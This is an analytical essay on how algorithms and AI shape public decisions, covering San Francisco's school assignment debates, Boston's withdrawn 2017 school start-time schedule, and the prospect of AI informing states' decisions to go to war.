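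The results for some groups also differ from the averages. Under zones with reserved places, 20 per cent of Black children would attend one of the high-poverty schools, compared with 9 per cent under the citywide policy. The share of Black children getting one of their top three programmes would fall from 94 per cent to 57 per cent under zones, but only to 92 per cent under the citywide policy. Their average journey would be 1.27 miles under zones and 2.24 miles under the citywide policy. A board that cared most about Black children's access to mixed schools would have had a strong case for the citywide policy, despite the longer journeys.

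The board instead made diversity, proximity and predictability its goals, with diversity the most important, and did not include choice. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* lists 11 committee meetings and 12 community workshops before the board approved zones with reserved places in December 2020. An elected body therefore made the value judgment explicitly and in public. But families from the groups the policy was supposed to help had said they worried about losing choice, and the simulations suggested that Black children would lose the most.

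All these figures assume that the new policy won't cause anyone to leave the public schools. That assumption could easily fail, because nearly 20 per cent of families who applied were already leaving for private or charter schools. Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026), in *School Choice and Segregation*, found that children in neighbouring Oakland were more likely to stay in the district if they were offered their first choice. Even so, their simulations showed that giving low-income children priority at schools in wealthier areas would greatly reduce segregation, with very little effect on how many children stayed and no fall in the overall share offered a school they preferred. Trade-offs as severe as San Francisco's are therefore not inevitable, because their severity depends partly on geography and existing priorities.

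Showing people realistic options before asking what they value also helps. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer found in *Optimization Meets Participation* that people involved in designing San Francisco's zones often struggled to state their preferences until they had seen workable maps. Software is well suited to producing those maps.

### What no assignment rule could do

If 300 children want 100 places at good schools, at least 200 will be disappointed under any algorithm. An algorithm can fill more of the places and change which children get them, but it can't add places at good schools.

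*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) uses San Francisco to show the limits of distributing public resources according to individual preferences. A family that wants its local school to have a full-time librarian and less racism can't request either in a ranked list, and can only rank that school lower. If many families do this, they may make matters worse, because the school loses pupils and the funding that comes with them. The district had hoped that competition would improve schools, but Robertson and colleagues found that parents relied heavily on reputation, which partly reflected racial and class stereotypes, and that under-resourced schools had few means of competing.

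They argue that assignment algorithms belong to a politics that treats parents as consumers. On a different view of equity, the district would put more money into schools in poor neighbourhoods and protect local children's access to them. An algorithm that assigns places can do little to achieve that. This seems right, but it isn't an objection to using an algorithm to assign the existing places, because some schools would be more popular than others even if the district spent its money perfectly.

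Housing also limits what an assignment method can achieve. When rich and poor families live in different parts of a city, some children have to travel for schools to be mixed, so no method can give every child a school that is both nearby and mixed. School timetabling can involve similarly unavoidable trade-offs.

### Back to neighbourhood schools

The zone policy never took effect. A 2021 poster by Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues gave the policy's starting date as 2023–24, and their later paper gave 2024–25. SFUSD's *Extending Student Assignment Policy Timeline by One Year to 2026-27* (2022) delayed it again to allow more time to draw maps. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) announced that "due to district circumstances" the policy wouldn't start in 2026–27, and that citywide choice would continue.

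On 13 October 2026, the board voted five to two for a system based on neighbourhood schools. According to SFUSD (2026), every family would be guaranteed a place at an elementary school near home and could still apply to citywide programmes such as language immersion. The board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the system would start with children who enrol in 2028–29.

The board's choice was less popular than one of the alternatives. *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the board had also considered letting families with a neighbourhood place apply to any other school with room. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72 per cent said this option would meet their needs, compared with 48 per cent for the plan the board chose. *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) found that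 many parents expect to dislike the replacement even more than the lottery.

The survey isn't decisive, because it asked respondents about their own needs, and a school board has to consider everyone's. Supporters on the board argued that the existing system mainly helps families with the time to navigate it, while schools in poorer neighbourhoods lose pupils. Parents objected that restricting choice could hurt lower-income families most. The 2017 data give this objection some weight. About three-quarters of the children who had priority because of their neighbourhood's test scores enrolled outside the qualifying areas. Many disadvantaged families were therefore using the freedom that the new plan would restrict. The district says it will invest in every neighbourhood's schools, starting with the most underserved. Whether that will make up for the lost choice is a factual question that nobody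 can answer yet.

There is little reason to expect the new system to make schools more mixed. Early in the redesign, the Stanford team simulated giving every child a neighbourhood place with the option of applying elsewhere. It found no improvement in diversity over the existing system and dropped the idea. The team's final paper appeared about three weeks after the 2026 vote. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reproduces its abstract, which concludes that "no policy dominates another policy". In 2020 the board had called diversity its most important goal, but by 2026 it was willing to give up some prospect of diversity for certainty and a school nearby. New data didn't require that change. An elected board may change its priorities, and voters can remove members who get them wrong, even where residents can't vote on the priorities directly.

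SFUSD explains the decision by saying, "Where your child goes to school should not come down to luck." For the child, it will still depend on luck under the new system, because it will depend much more on where the parents can afford to live.

### What matching replaced elsewhere

The best defence of matching algorithms is how badly some districts assigned places before adopting them. According to Chalkbeat (2015), New York City's high-school system before 2003 left about a third of incoming ninth-graders without a school until just before the year began. It also encouraged principals to admit students through back channels, and families needed complicated strategies to get into popular schools. The city then adopted deferred acceptance with Roth's help. Informal systems like the old one also give some students priority, but they favour people who know the principal without a board ever having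 to vote for that rule.

San Francisco's parents still found ways around the algorithm. On Reddit, they advised each other to visit the enrolment office repeatedly, to stay on waiting lists until ten days into the school year or to leave for private schools. These tactics are easier for people with money and flexible jobs. A system that gave officials more discretion would probably reward such persistence more.

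New York's experience is good evidence that matching is better than back channels, but much weaker evidence that citywide matching is better than neighbourhood assignment, which also follows a written rule and is far easier to understand. San Francisco will still need technical work after it abolishes the lottery. Demographers will help to draw the new boundaries, and the district has to set tiebreakers for programmes with too many applicants, so the board will again have to decide which students get priority.

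A written algorithm can make such decisions easier to challenge, because anyone can read the priorities and test whether the program follows them. San Francisco lost much of that advantage by not publishing the details of its software. If the district had published the algorithm in 2011 as promised, outside economists might have noticed years earlier that it wasn't safe for parents to list their true preferences.

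## Boston's plan for new school start times

On 7 December 2017, Boston's school district announced new start times for most of its schools. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had computed the schedule, and the School Committee, which governs the district, had unanimously approved the policy behind it the day before. The superintendent withdrew the schedule fifteen days after the announcement. Unlike San Francisco's assignment algorithm, the program left every child at the same school and changed only the hours.

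Start times depend on one another because schools share buses. A bus that drops off one school's pupils at 7:15 can collect another's for 8:15, but two schools that both open at 8:15 need separate buses. In 1990, Boston divided its schools into three groups, which opened at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and promised to rotate the times every five years. The MIT team, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), report in *From School Buses to Start Times* that the city never did so. By 2017, about 74 per cent of high-school students started before 8:00, although changes in the body clock at puberty make it hard for teenagers to fall asleep early. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to open later than those in poorer ones, and poorer teenagers were more likely to start before 7:30.

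Officials had discussed the problem since at least 1998. In 2007 the committee let ten high schools try later starts (Gewertz, 2007). But planners drew bus routes by hand and couldn't work out what a new citywide schedule would cost.

### What the district asked families

In spring 2017 Boston Public Schools asked parents and staff to rate start times between 7:00 and 9:30. Its presentation to the committee, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), reports answers from 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but there was no consensus. At one large elementary school, each start time on the list had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates, so the survey reflected the wishes of better-off families more accurately.

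Bertsimas and colleagues calculated that following those preferences could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars for each extra point of community satisfaction. The district therefore looked for goals that families might share despite wanting different times. It settled on four: more high-school students starting after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower bus spending, which could free money for classrooms. It also wanted to pursue all four equitably.

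Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, notes in The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* that officials had also considered the goal of "minimizing overall change in the system" but dropped it in favor of others. Leaving it out mattered a great deal later.

### The bus routes

The district ran a public competition in 2017 for two programs, one to route buses and one to set start times. The MIT team won both parts.

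The routing program first assigns children to stops within walking distance, then joins the stops into trips to each school. It produces several sets of trips per school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides. It then picks one set for each school by considering the whole city, because the best routes for one school may leave a bus in the wrong place for its next trip. Finally, it gives each bus its full itinerary. In tests, results improved by 20 per cent when the program computed two sets per school and chose among them for all schools together.

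The program could serve Boston with 530 buses, compared with 650 under the manual routes. To ease the transition, the district removed only 50 buses in autumn 2017, and reportedly saved almost $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. In 2019 the program was in its third year of use, and staff adjusted the routes by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019).

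### Choosing every start time at once

The second program had to choose a start time for each school. If 125 schools could each open at any of ten times, there would be 10¹²⁵ possible schedules, far too many to work out bus routes for every one of them.

Bertsimas and colleagues made the problem manageable by estimating the cost of buses from pairs of schools. For each pair, and each combination of start times, they scored how easily the same buses could serve both schools without long waits or empty journeys. With 125 schools and ten times, that takes 7,750 pairs × 100 combinations, or 775,000 numbers. The program then minimises a total of the form

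Σ *a*(*S*, *t*) + Σ *b*(*S*, *t*, *S*′, *t*′)

where *a* is the penalty for opening school *S* at time *t*, and *b* is the penalty for opening *S* at *t* while another school, *S*′, opens at *t*′. The bus estimate belongs in *b*. So does a rule against large neighbouring high schools finishing together, which could make nearby transit stops unsafe. A penalty for teenagers who start before 8:00 belongs in *a*, because it depends on only one school's time.

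Even this simplified problem is too large to solve exactly. The program starts with a schedule, then repeatedly picks a few schools at random and finds their best times while holding the others fixed, until it stops finding improvements. It can miss the best schedule, though it came close in tests on invented districts.

Each goal also has a weight, and the weighted goals are added into a single score, which is one form of multi-objective optimisation. The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, which chose a schedule that their paper labels "Optimal". In effect, officials set the weights by comparing the results of different weights, which is more sensible than picking numbers in advance. But the schedule was optimal only for people who shared the priorities behind it.

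An invented example shows how much one weight can matter. A high school has 400 students and an elementary school has 300. One can open at 7:30 and the other at 8:30 using the same buses, or both can open at 8:30 with ten extra buses. Each young child who starts before 8:00 adds 2 points to a schedule's total, each extra bus adds 100, and the schedule with the lowest total wins.

| Schedule | Teenagers before 8:00 | Young children before 8:00 | Extra buses | Total if each early teenager adds 1 | Total if each early teenager adds 2 |
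|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school first | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 800 |
| Elementary school first | 0 | 300 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Both at 8:30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the weight on teenagers is raised from 1 to 2, the young children get the early start instead. If an extra bus then added only 50 points, both schools would open at 8:30.

None of Boston's four goals penalized early starts for young children. In the example, that would mean giving those early starts a weight of zero, so "elementary school first" would win with a total of 0 however little the district cared about teenagers. The goal of finishing before 4:00 made elementary school start times even earlier.

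Officials defended this partly on factual grounds. CBS News' *Boston Parents Voice Concerns Over New School Start Times* quotes John Hanlon, the district's operations chief, saying that research favoured 7:15 or 7:30 over 9:30 for elementary pupils. But WGBH (2017) reported that the superintendent, Tommy Chang, and committee members acknowledged there was little research on such early starts for that age group. Martin West's *Not So Apolitical, After All*, in Education Next, describes a later study that gives Hanlon's view some support. Children in Florida who moved across a time-zone boundary, and so gained up to an hour of daylight before school, did better on tests only if they had gone through puberty. That is good evidence for starting high school later, but much weaker evidence for starting a five-year-old's school day more than two hours earlier, and the study did not examine who would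 look after young children at 1:15 in the afternoon.

### From the vote to the withdrawal

The committee approved the goals on 6 December, and families learned their own schools' times the next day. The new schedule would cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent. But about 85 per cent of schools would change their times, by a median of one hour, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which the MIT team wrote with district officials.

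Some changes were much larger. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. One elementary school's day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10. One father, an attorney, said his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school.

A petition against the schedule gathered more than 4,500 signatures within three days and eventually nearly 9,000. On 13 December, more than 80 people signed up to complain at a committee meeting, where some parents booed Chang and others carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". The district held ten more public meetings, which drew about 100 people each. On 22 December, Chang announced that the new times would not take effect. In his letter, which appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new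 bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the schedule would have met its academic goals but said it disrupted families more than the district had intended.

### Why the routes survived

The routing program made busing cheaper, while children still went to school at the same time and spent about as long on the bus, so few families had a reason to object. But the start times affected jobs, childcare and sleep. Sébastien Martin of the MIT team told Education Week (2019) that start times are "not only about busing".

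Routing involves value judgments. For example, the program trades children's walking distance against the number of stops. But it also sets a maximum walk and a maximum ride for each child, so it can't give one child a three-hour journey to make a saving elsewhere. The start-time plan gave families no comparable protection against an extreme change. Joi Ito of MIT notes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the team could have added limits to rule out some of the most unpopular results, such as school days that ended around 1:30.

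The district also introduced the routes cautiously, removing fewer than half the buses that the program calculated it could spare. But it wanted to change nearly every school's hours in a single autumn.

A weight on stability would also have changed the calculation. In the invented example, suppose the high school already opens first, each teenager who starts early adds 2 points, and each pupil whose start time changes adds a penalty *s*. Keeping the present schedule scores 800, while putting the elementary school first scores 600 + 700*s*. The present schedule has the lower, and so better, score if *s* is more than about 0.29. A district that cared even moderately about disruption might have kept its old schedule, including the early starts for teenagers. Keeping it isn't obviously the right answer, but families never had the chance to argue for it before the vote.

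The financial benefit was also uncertain, while some parents faced thousands of dollars in childcare bills. The paper with district officials gives a further saving of $12 million a year, and Bertsimas and colleagues mention up to $18 million. The figure given at one public meeting was $5 million to $10 million for the routes and start times combined, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback*.

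### Did the algorithm do what officials asked?

On the day Chang withdrew the schedule, the Boston Globe published an article by Ito and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union, who told readers not to blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked. They were largely right, because officials chose the goals and picked the schedule, and the same program could have produced a less disruptive one.

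The Henderson School teaches disabled and non-disabled children together from kindergarten through high school, and about 42 per cent of its 852 students had special needs. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic students, yet its plan moved the school's start from 8:30 to 7:15. One father told WBUR that his three-year-old daughter, who was fed through a tube overnight, needed almost two hours to get ready.

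Officials later said they thought earlier times would suit special-needs students because the early buses were more reliable. So the schedule may have given the Henderson priority in the sense they intended. The parents understood priority differently, and they knew much more about their children's mornings. If somebody had shown them a draft, they could have pointed out the problem in a few minutes.

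In the district's defense, NBC Boston reported that the committee considered more than 16,000 responses over 18 months. But the Boston Education Justice Alliance, in a statement on the Boston Teachers Union's website, objected that nobody had asked parents whether they would accept earlier elementary schools in return for later high schools. The survey asked parents how they felt about times such as 7:15, but not what they would give up so that teenagers could sleep more. Many parents may also have assumed that an unpopular time was unlikely to be chosen.

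Roy Karp, the father from the Henderson, made a similar complaint in his *BPS Parent*. He wrote that the parents' council for special education heard about the new policy only two days before the district announced the times. The district's presentation lists a mid-November meeting with that council, so its members had some contact with officials, but they had no chance to check how the schedule would affect their own lives.

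The district asked many people what they wanted but hardly consulted them about the resulting schedule. Few people can tell whether they accept "later high schools, earlier elementary schools" until they know it means a 7:15 start for their own child.

### Three meanings of equity

Chang argued that the new schedule was fairer. Under the existing one, 10 per cent of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would start before 8:00.

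Accounts differ on how the program achieved this. Ellen Goodman writes that it optimised for equity under the district's guidelines, whereas Chang said the times would be more balanced because race had not been a factor in setting them. The balance may have been partly a by-product of the reshuffle. Whiter and better-off areas already had more of the popular times, according to a Boston Globe report reposted by The Living Library, so almost any large change would have narrowed the gap.

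Whether the result was equitable depends on what equity means, and Ellen Goodman sets out three possibilities. If it means equal shares of unpopular times, the plan did very well. If it means equal disruption, the plan did badly, since the share of young children with early starts would rise by almost 40 percentage points among white pupils and by almost 20 among Black pupils. If it means giving families times that suit their needs, equal percentages don't show whether the plan was equitable, because the same early finish may inconvenience one family and cause a parent in another to lose a job.

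Civil rights groups relied on the third meaning. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations argued that parents of colour would find it harder to collect a child at 1:15 or pay for care until the evening, because they more often had low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. The district's equity statement had recognised that change might be especially hard for lower-income families.

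*BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, by the parents' group QUEST, makes a simpler objection, that sharing hardship equally doesn't make a plan good. It says that families in every racial group would lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00. But Ellen Goodman reports that about 54 per cent of each group would have those times, up from at most 39 per cent. The two accounts probably differ because her figures cover all grades and QUEST's cover only elementary schools. Teenagers would gain many of the popular times that younger children would lose.

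The critics were right that equal shares are a poor test on their own, since a district could pass by opening every school at 5:00 a.m. But looking only at elementary schools is also misleading, because it leaves out the Black and Latino teenagers who would have gained sleep under the plan. Some of their younger siblings would have lost sleep. The main value judgment in the schedule was how to weigh the teenagers' gain against the younger children's loss, and comparing racial groups doesn't settle that.

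### Who protested

Ito changed his mind after meeting the MIT researchers, who showed him a photograph of the protesting parents. Nearly all the parents were white, while only about 15 per cent of the district's pupils were. He came to think that privileged families had helped stop a fairer schedule, and that people would have agreed it was better overall if they had understood its goals. WGBH also described the crowd on 13 December as mostly white. Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that the researchers noticed most critics there came from wealthier parts of the city.

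This is decent evidence about who attended one meeting, but other opponents were not well off. A single mother of five told the committee she already couldn't afford after-school programmes. At the later meetings in Dorchester and Mattapan, another single mother said her daughter would have to get up at 5:00 and she would have to pay for care from 1:15 until 6:00. The NAACP and its allies understood the schedule's purpose and supported later start times for high schools, but still opposed the schedule. This is hard to reconcile with Ito's view that better explanation would have won people over.

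Better-off parents probably did make the opposition louder and quicker. Those who gained were quieter, although many high-school students and their parents celebrated online. The protests therefore don't show that most families opposed the plan, but they do show that it placed serious burdens on some of the people it was supposed to help. The district had no good estimate of those burdens.

### Start times since the withdrawal

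Chang left his post about six months later. In December 2018 the City Council held a hearing on replacing the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, with an elected one. A founder of a parents' group that had opposed the schedule said the committee didn't seem accountable to families.

The old extremes remained. A list of 2018–19 times from Boston Public Schools has Boston Latin Academy, which teaches teenagers, opening at 7:20 and Bates Elementary at 9:30. The district kept working with the MIT team on transport, K-12 Dive reported, but appears not to have attempted another citywide change to start times. Other American districts are now moving their high schools later, according to Valley (2026), in *Are schools hitting snooze on an easy academic boost?*

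Although the plan failed, working on it let Boston's officials estimate for the first time what a proposed change would cost and whom it would affect. Will Eger, who worked on the project for the district, told Route Fifty that this was "really eye opening for us". Parents could explore the options in a similar way only after the plan was withdrawn, when the Boston Globe published a simulation that let readers weigh cost, parents' preferences and students' health against one another. Ellen Goodman suggests that districts provide such tools while a schedule is still a draft, along with a way for families to ask how changing one school's start time would affect everyone else's.

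Two of the Boston researchers, Delarue and Martin, later tried something close to this in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes how their software found thousands of reasonable schedules, which policymakers explored with interactive tools before choosing one for 2021–22. The Darden School of Business, where Delarue works, says the new times saved more than $5 million in bus costs.

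San Francisco's success suggests that it helps to let decision-makers compare schedules before choosing one, though the evidence comes from the people who built the tools. San Francisco also had an advantage over Boston, because a new California law required later high-school starts. The legislature had already decided that teenagers' sleep came first, so the district only had to arrange everything else around it.

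## Artificial intelligence in the decision to go to war

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, expect AI to soon influence the resort to force, meaning a state's decision to start a war or a military intervention. Most research on military AI deals with how armies fight once a war has begun. A government that starts a war because of a bad forecast usually can't undo it, whereas Boston's superintendent could withdraw an unpopular schedule fifteen days after announcing it.

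They describe two ways AI could play a part. One is automated self-defence, in which a machine responds to a perceived attack before anyone can approve the response, and so may start a war. Underwater drones from two rival navies might react to each other until one fires, or a cyber-defence system might retaliate and cause physical damage. The other is decision-support software, which leaves the decision to leaders.

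Automated defences and decision-support systems both involve value judgments, but people make them at different times. The designers of an automated defence must decide in advance how strong the signs of an attack must be before it fires. With decision support, leaders can still weigh the considerations themselves when they face the decision, unless the software has already weighed them in producing its advice.

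### Documented uses, reports and forecasts

There is good evidence that governments have access to these tools. Erskine and Miller recount that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to make their models available for US national security work through defence companies. One of those defence companies, Scale AI, advertised a version of Meta's model for planning military operations and understanding adversaries' weaknesses. Intelligence agencies also use AI to collect and analyse information, some of which eventually reaches the people who decide on war.

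The evidence that AI can predict attacks comes mostly from people who helped build the tools. Contractors working with US special forces in Afghanistan built a program called Raven Sentry, which reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with 70 per cent accuracy. That figure means little without a count of the attacks the program missed and the false alarms it raised. Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead. The company has a strong incentive to publicise this success and not to mention any wars it predicted that never happened.

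Reports from 2026 describe the use of AI in fighting wars. According to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, the US military has used AI more extensively in the Iran war than in any earlier one, including Palantir's Maven system, which analyses data and recommends possible operations. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, cites press reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran campaign and in the raid on Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. These reports do not show that anyone consulted a model about whether to begin either operation.

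The idea that AI will directly advise leaders on starting wars is therefore a forecast. Erskine and Miller call it "imminent and inevitable", but also describe their proposal as speculative. They reason that AI is already common in other important decisions, that states fear falling behind their rivals and that technology companies now profit from military work. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because governments have so far refused to automate nuclear launches. But deliberations about war are secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that there are none. Direct and indirect influence are also hard to separate. If a model wrote most of the intelligence summary that a president reads during a crisis, software is already informing the decision.

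### Dividing up a decision to intervene

The just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when and how states may fight, sets several conditions for going to war. Each involves questions of fact and value.

| Condition | Questions that evidence could settle | Questions that require a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Can the other state attack, and does it intend to? Is a massacre under way? | Which wrongs are serious enough to justify a war? |
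| Last resort | Would sanctions or talks work, and how soon? | How long may people suffer while others try them? |
| Reasonable prospect of success | Which side would win, and how quickly? | What would count as success? |
| Proportionality | How many people would die with a war and without one? | How much do deaths on each side count, and what is independence worth? |

Software can help most with the factual questions, though some of those are very hard. Satellites can count the tanks at a border, which is evidence of what a state can do. Its intent is harder to establish, because its leader may not have decided and may be waiting to see how the neighbours react. A government that mobilises because a model predicts an attack could provoke that attack, and the prediction would then look correct.

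The prospect of success seems the easiest condition to calculate, but Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that nobody can calculate it without first defining success. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. A model could estimate the odds of each, but Ukrainians have to decide which is worth fighting for. In Libya in 2011, a good model would surely have predicted NATO's quick victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the country fell apart afterwards.

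Renic fears that AI will encourage leaders to treat war as an engineering exercise. His best example is Vietnam, where American decision-makers measured progress by the number of enemy dead and underestimated how long the other side would keep fighting. But they did this with ordinary statistics. The remedy is to decide what a war is for before estimating the odds of success, which a government can do with or without AI.

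Renic also objects that will, morale and luck can't be measured. That is a reason to distrust precise forecasts of how long an army will keep fighting, but the question is still a factual one, and forecasting the answer is not a value judgment. He is more convincing when he writes that what a just peace is and what should be sacrificed for it are "moral and political questions, not technical ones".

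### How probable must an attack be?

Suppose a state believes that a rival may be about to attack, and must either strike first or wait. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is coming. If it is, war will follow either way and do harm *C*, and waiting will add harm *M* because the rival strikes first. If no attack is coming, striking does harm *F* and waiting does none.

| | An attack is coming (probability *p*) | No attack is coming (probability 1 − *p*) |
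|---|---|---|
| Strike first | *C* | *F* |
| Wait | *C* + *M* | 0 |

The expected harm of striking is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected harm of waiting is *pC* + *pM*. Since *pC* appears in both, it cancels out, and striking does less expected harm when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The same rule determined when to sound a warning, except that people can cancel a warning. The threshold is again 0.1 if *M* is nine times *F*, and 0.5 if they are equal.

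Software may be able to estimate *p*, and perhaps how many people would die in each case. But those estimates alone don't determine *F* and *M*, which also depend on whose deaths count and how much. Suppose a needless strike would kill 9,000 foreign civilians and lead to retaliation that kills 1,000 of the state's own citizens. Suppose also that if the attack is real, waiting would lead to 9,000 more deaths among the state's citizens than striking first, and the same number of foreign deaths. If a foreign life counts *v* times as much as a citizen's, then *F* is 1,000 + 9,000*v* and *M* is 9,000.

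| Weight on a foreign life | *F* | *M* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 9,000 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.53 |

A forecast of 30 per cent would therefore justify a strike for a leader who gives foreign lives no weight, but not for one who gives them half the weight of citizens' lives, even if both accept every prediction in the intelligence report.

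Many people would reject a low threshold regardless of how the harms compare. If a state strikes when the probability is just over 0.1, about nine in ten such strikes will hit a country that wasn't about to attack. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about to what extent this allows a state to strike first. Someone who thinks a government needs strong evidence before it kills people will want a minimum value of *p*, whatever *F* and *M* are, and choosing that minimum is also a value judgment.

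Leaders can also misread *p* badly, because attacks are rare. A detector might catch 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. If an attack comes on one day in 10,000, then over a million days the detector would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so the probability of an attack when the alarm sounds is only about 1 per cent. A president who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" might assume that an attack is almost certain.

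The calculation leaves out other options, such as putting forces on alert or telephoning the rival. These are often better than striking or simply waiting, and software that presents only two options makes them easy to overlook.

AI can also change *M*. Erskine and Miller describe how better ocean sensors and rapid analysis of surveillance could expose submarines and mobile missiles that a state relies on to retaliate. A state that might lose those weapons has more to fear from waiting, so *M* rises and the threshold falls. In a policy brief collected in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Benjamin Zala suggests that machine learning could instead make states more confident that their forces would survive a first strike, which would lower *M*. If *M* fell from 9 to 1 while *F* stayed at 1, the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and a frightened government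 would have much more reason to wait.

### Four complications

Erskine and Miller group the problems they foresee into four "complications". One is that machines may displace human judgment, on which deterrence depends. States try to predict one another by assuming that their opponents feel fear, hesitate and understand signals. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, imagines an underwater vehicle that mistakes a warning shot for an attack. She also considers systems that make mistakes because of poor training, because an enemy has corrupted their data or because two of them interact in ways that neither side intended.

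Individual users may defer to software too readily and lose the skill to do without it. Erskine and Miller partly blame the fluency of language models, which makes people credit them with judgment. But they go too far when they write that these models "always make things up" and that the results merely happen to be true sometimes. A program that works by predicting text can still be reliable at a particular task, and agencies can test how reliable it is. A model's forecasts of war are much harder to test because there are few wars to test them on.

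The next complication is opacity, because states have to justify a war to their own citizens and to other governments. Britain, for example, held an inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. Sarah Logan, a contributor to the project, points out that bureaucracies leave records of their deliberations, which can later be used to hold leaders to account. If a neural network supplied the decisive assessment, the minutes may contain only its output. Governments could reduce this problem by saving the data, the question and every answer, but they would still have to explain to the public why they believed the answer, which those records wouldn't show.

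The remaining complication is that each of the 18 US intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, might build its own system. A president could then receive several conflicting machine assessments during a nuclear crisis. Erskine and Miller see this as a further source of confusion, but it could also be useful. If one system puts the chance of attack at 5 per cent and another at 60, the president learns that nobody knows how likely an attack is. The greater danger may be that an official hides this disagreement by averaging the two figures and reporting 32.5 per cent.

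### May a leader delegate the start of a war?

Deeks argues that letting a machine respond with force may effectively delegate the decision to start a war. In *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, an interview published by UVA Law, she compares this with delegation to people. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without their approval. She asks whether such delegations are constitutional, whether Congress may limit them and, if not, whether it can at least require the president to report them, all of which was unclear before anyone proposed delegating to software.

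*Delegating War Powers* (2024) points out that every major American war of the past sixty years relied on authority that Congress had delegated to the president. An automated strike could therefore follow a chain of delegation from Congress to the president, then to the armed forces and finally to a program, and elected representatives might have debated only the first step.

Deeks doesn't conclude that such delegation is always unlawful. She thinks any state that wants automated responses should first check them against its own laws on delegating the use of force, and she urges Congress to legislate for strong oversight. Her longer article, *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, lists the drawbacks of passing these decisions down. Delegation can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable for the result, and it can move control of war from civilians to soldiers. Junior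 officials may overlook consequences for foreign policy or fail to do what the president intended.

These objections don't all apply to machines in the same way. A program with precise rules might follow the president's intentions more closely than a general would if its designers foresaw the situation. But a general can respond to an unforeseen situation by working out what the president would have wanted, asking for clarification or refusing to fire. Because a general can lose his job over a strike and a program can't, accountability for an automated strike has to rest with whoever approved the conditions for firing. This is possible only if a named person approved them and a legislature can find out what they were.

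International law also raises the question of whether a state is responsible for a machine's mistake. Deeks thinks an erroneous use of force will probably be unlawful unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has some other recognised excuse. This gives governments a reason to test their systems and protect their data. But holding a state responsible afterwards would do little to help the state it attacked, which might already have retaliated.

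### Responsibility and restraint

Erskine has argued separately that relying on AI could make states less willing to hold back, even if their leaders still sincerely believe in restraint. The duty to hold back belongs to states and the people who lead them. If leaders come to see software as capable of reasoning, they may treat it as having made the decision, and so feel less responsible for it. She calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility.

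Her second argument is that AI can make uncertain judgments look settled. Just war conditions require leaders to judge, for example, whether an attack is coming and whether peaceful measures have run out. If a system returns "attack likely: 87 per cent", leaders may believe they have met the conditions for war when they have only an uncertain estimate. Erskine and Jenny Davis also argue that states may gradually become worse at learning from other countries' criticism if they build AI into their institutions.

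The worry about responsibility is plausible, and it matters more in decisions about war than in private life. John Danaher suggests that people may sometimes welcome a machine that relieves them of a tragic choice, but this doesn't excuse a prime minister, because most of those who die will be other people. Erskine's argument is about psychology, though, and there is little direct evidence of how leaders would behave. Politicians have long been able to blame faulty intelligence from human analysts, and voters don't always accept that excuse.

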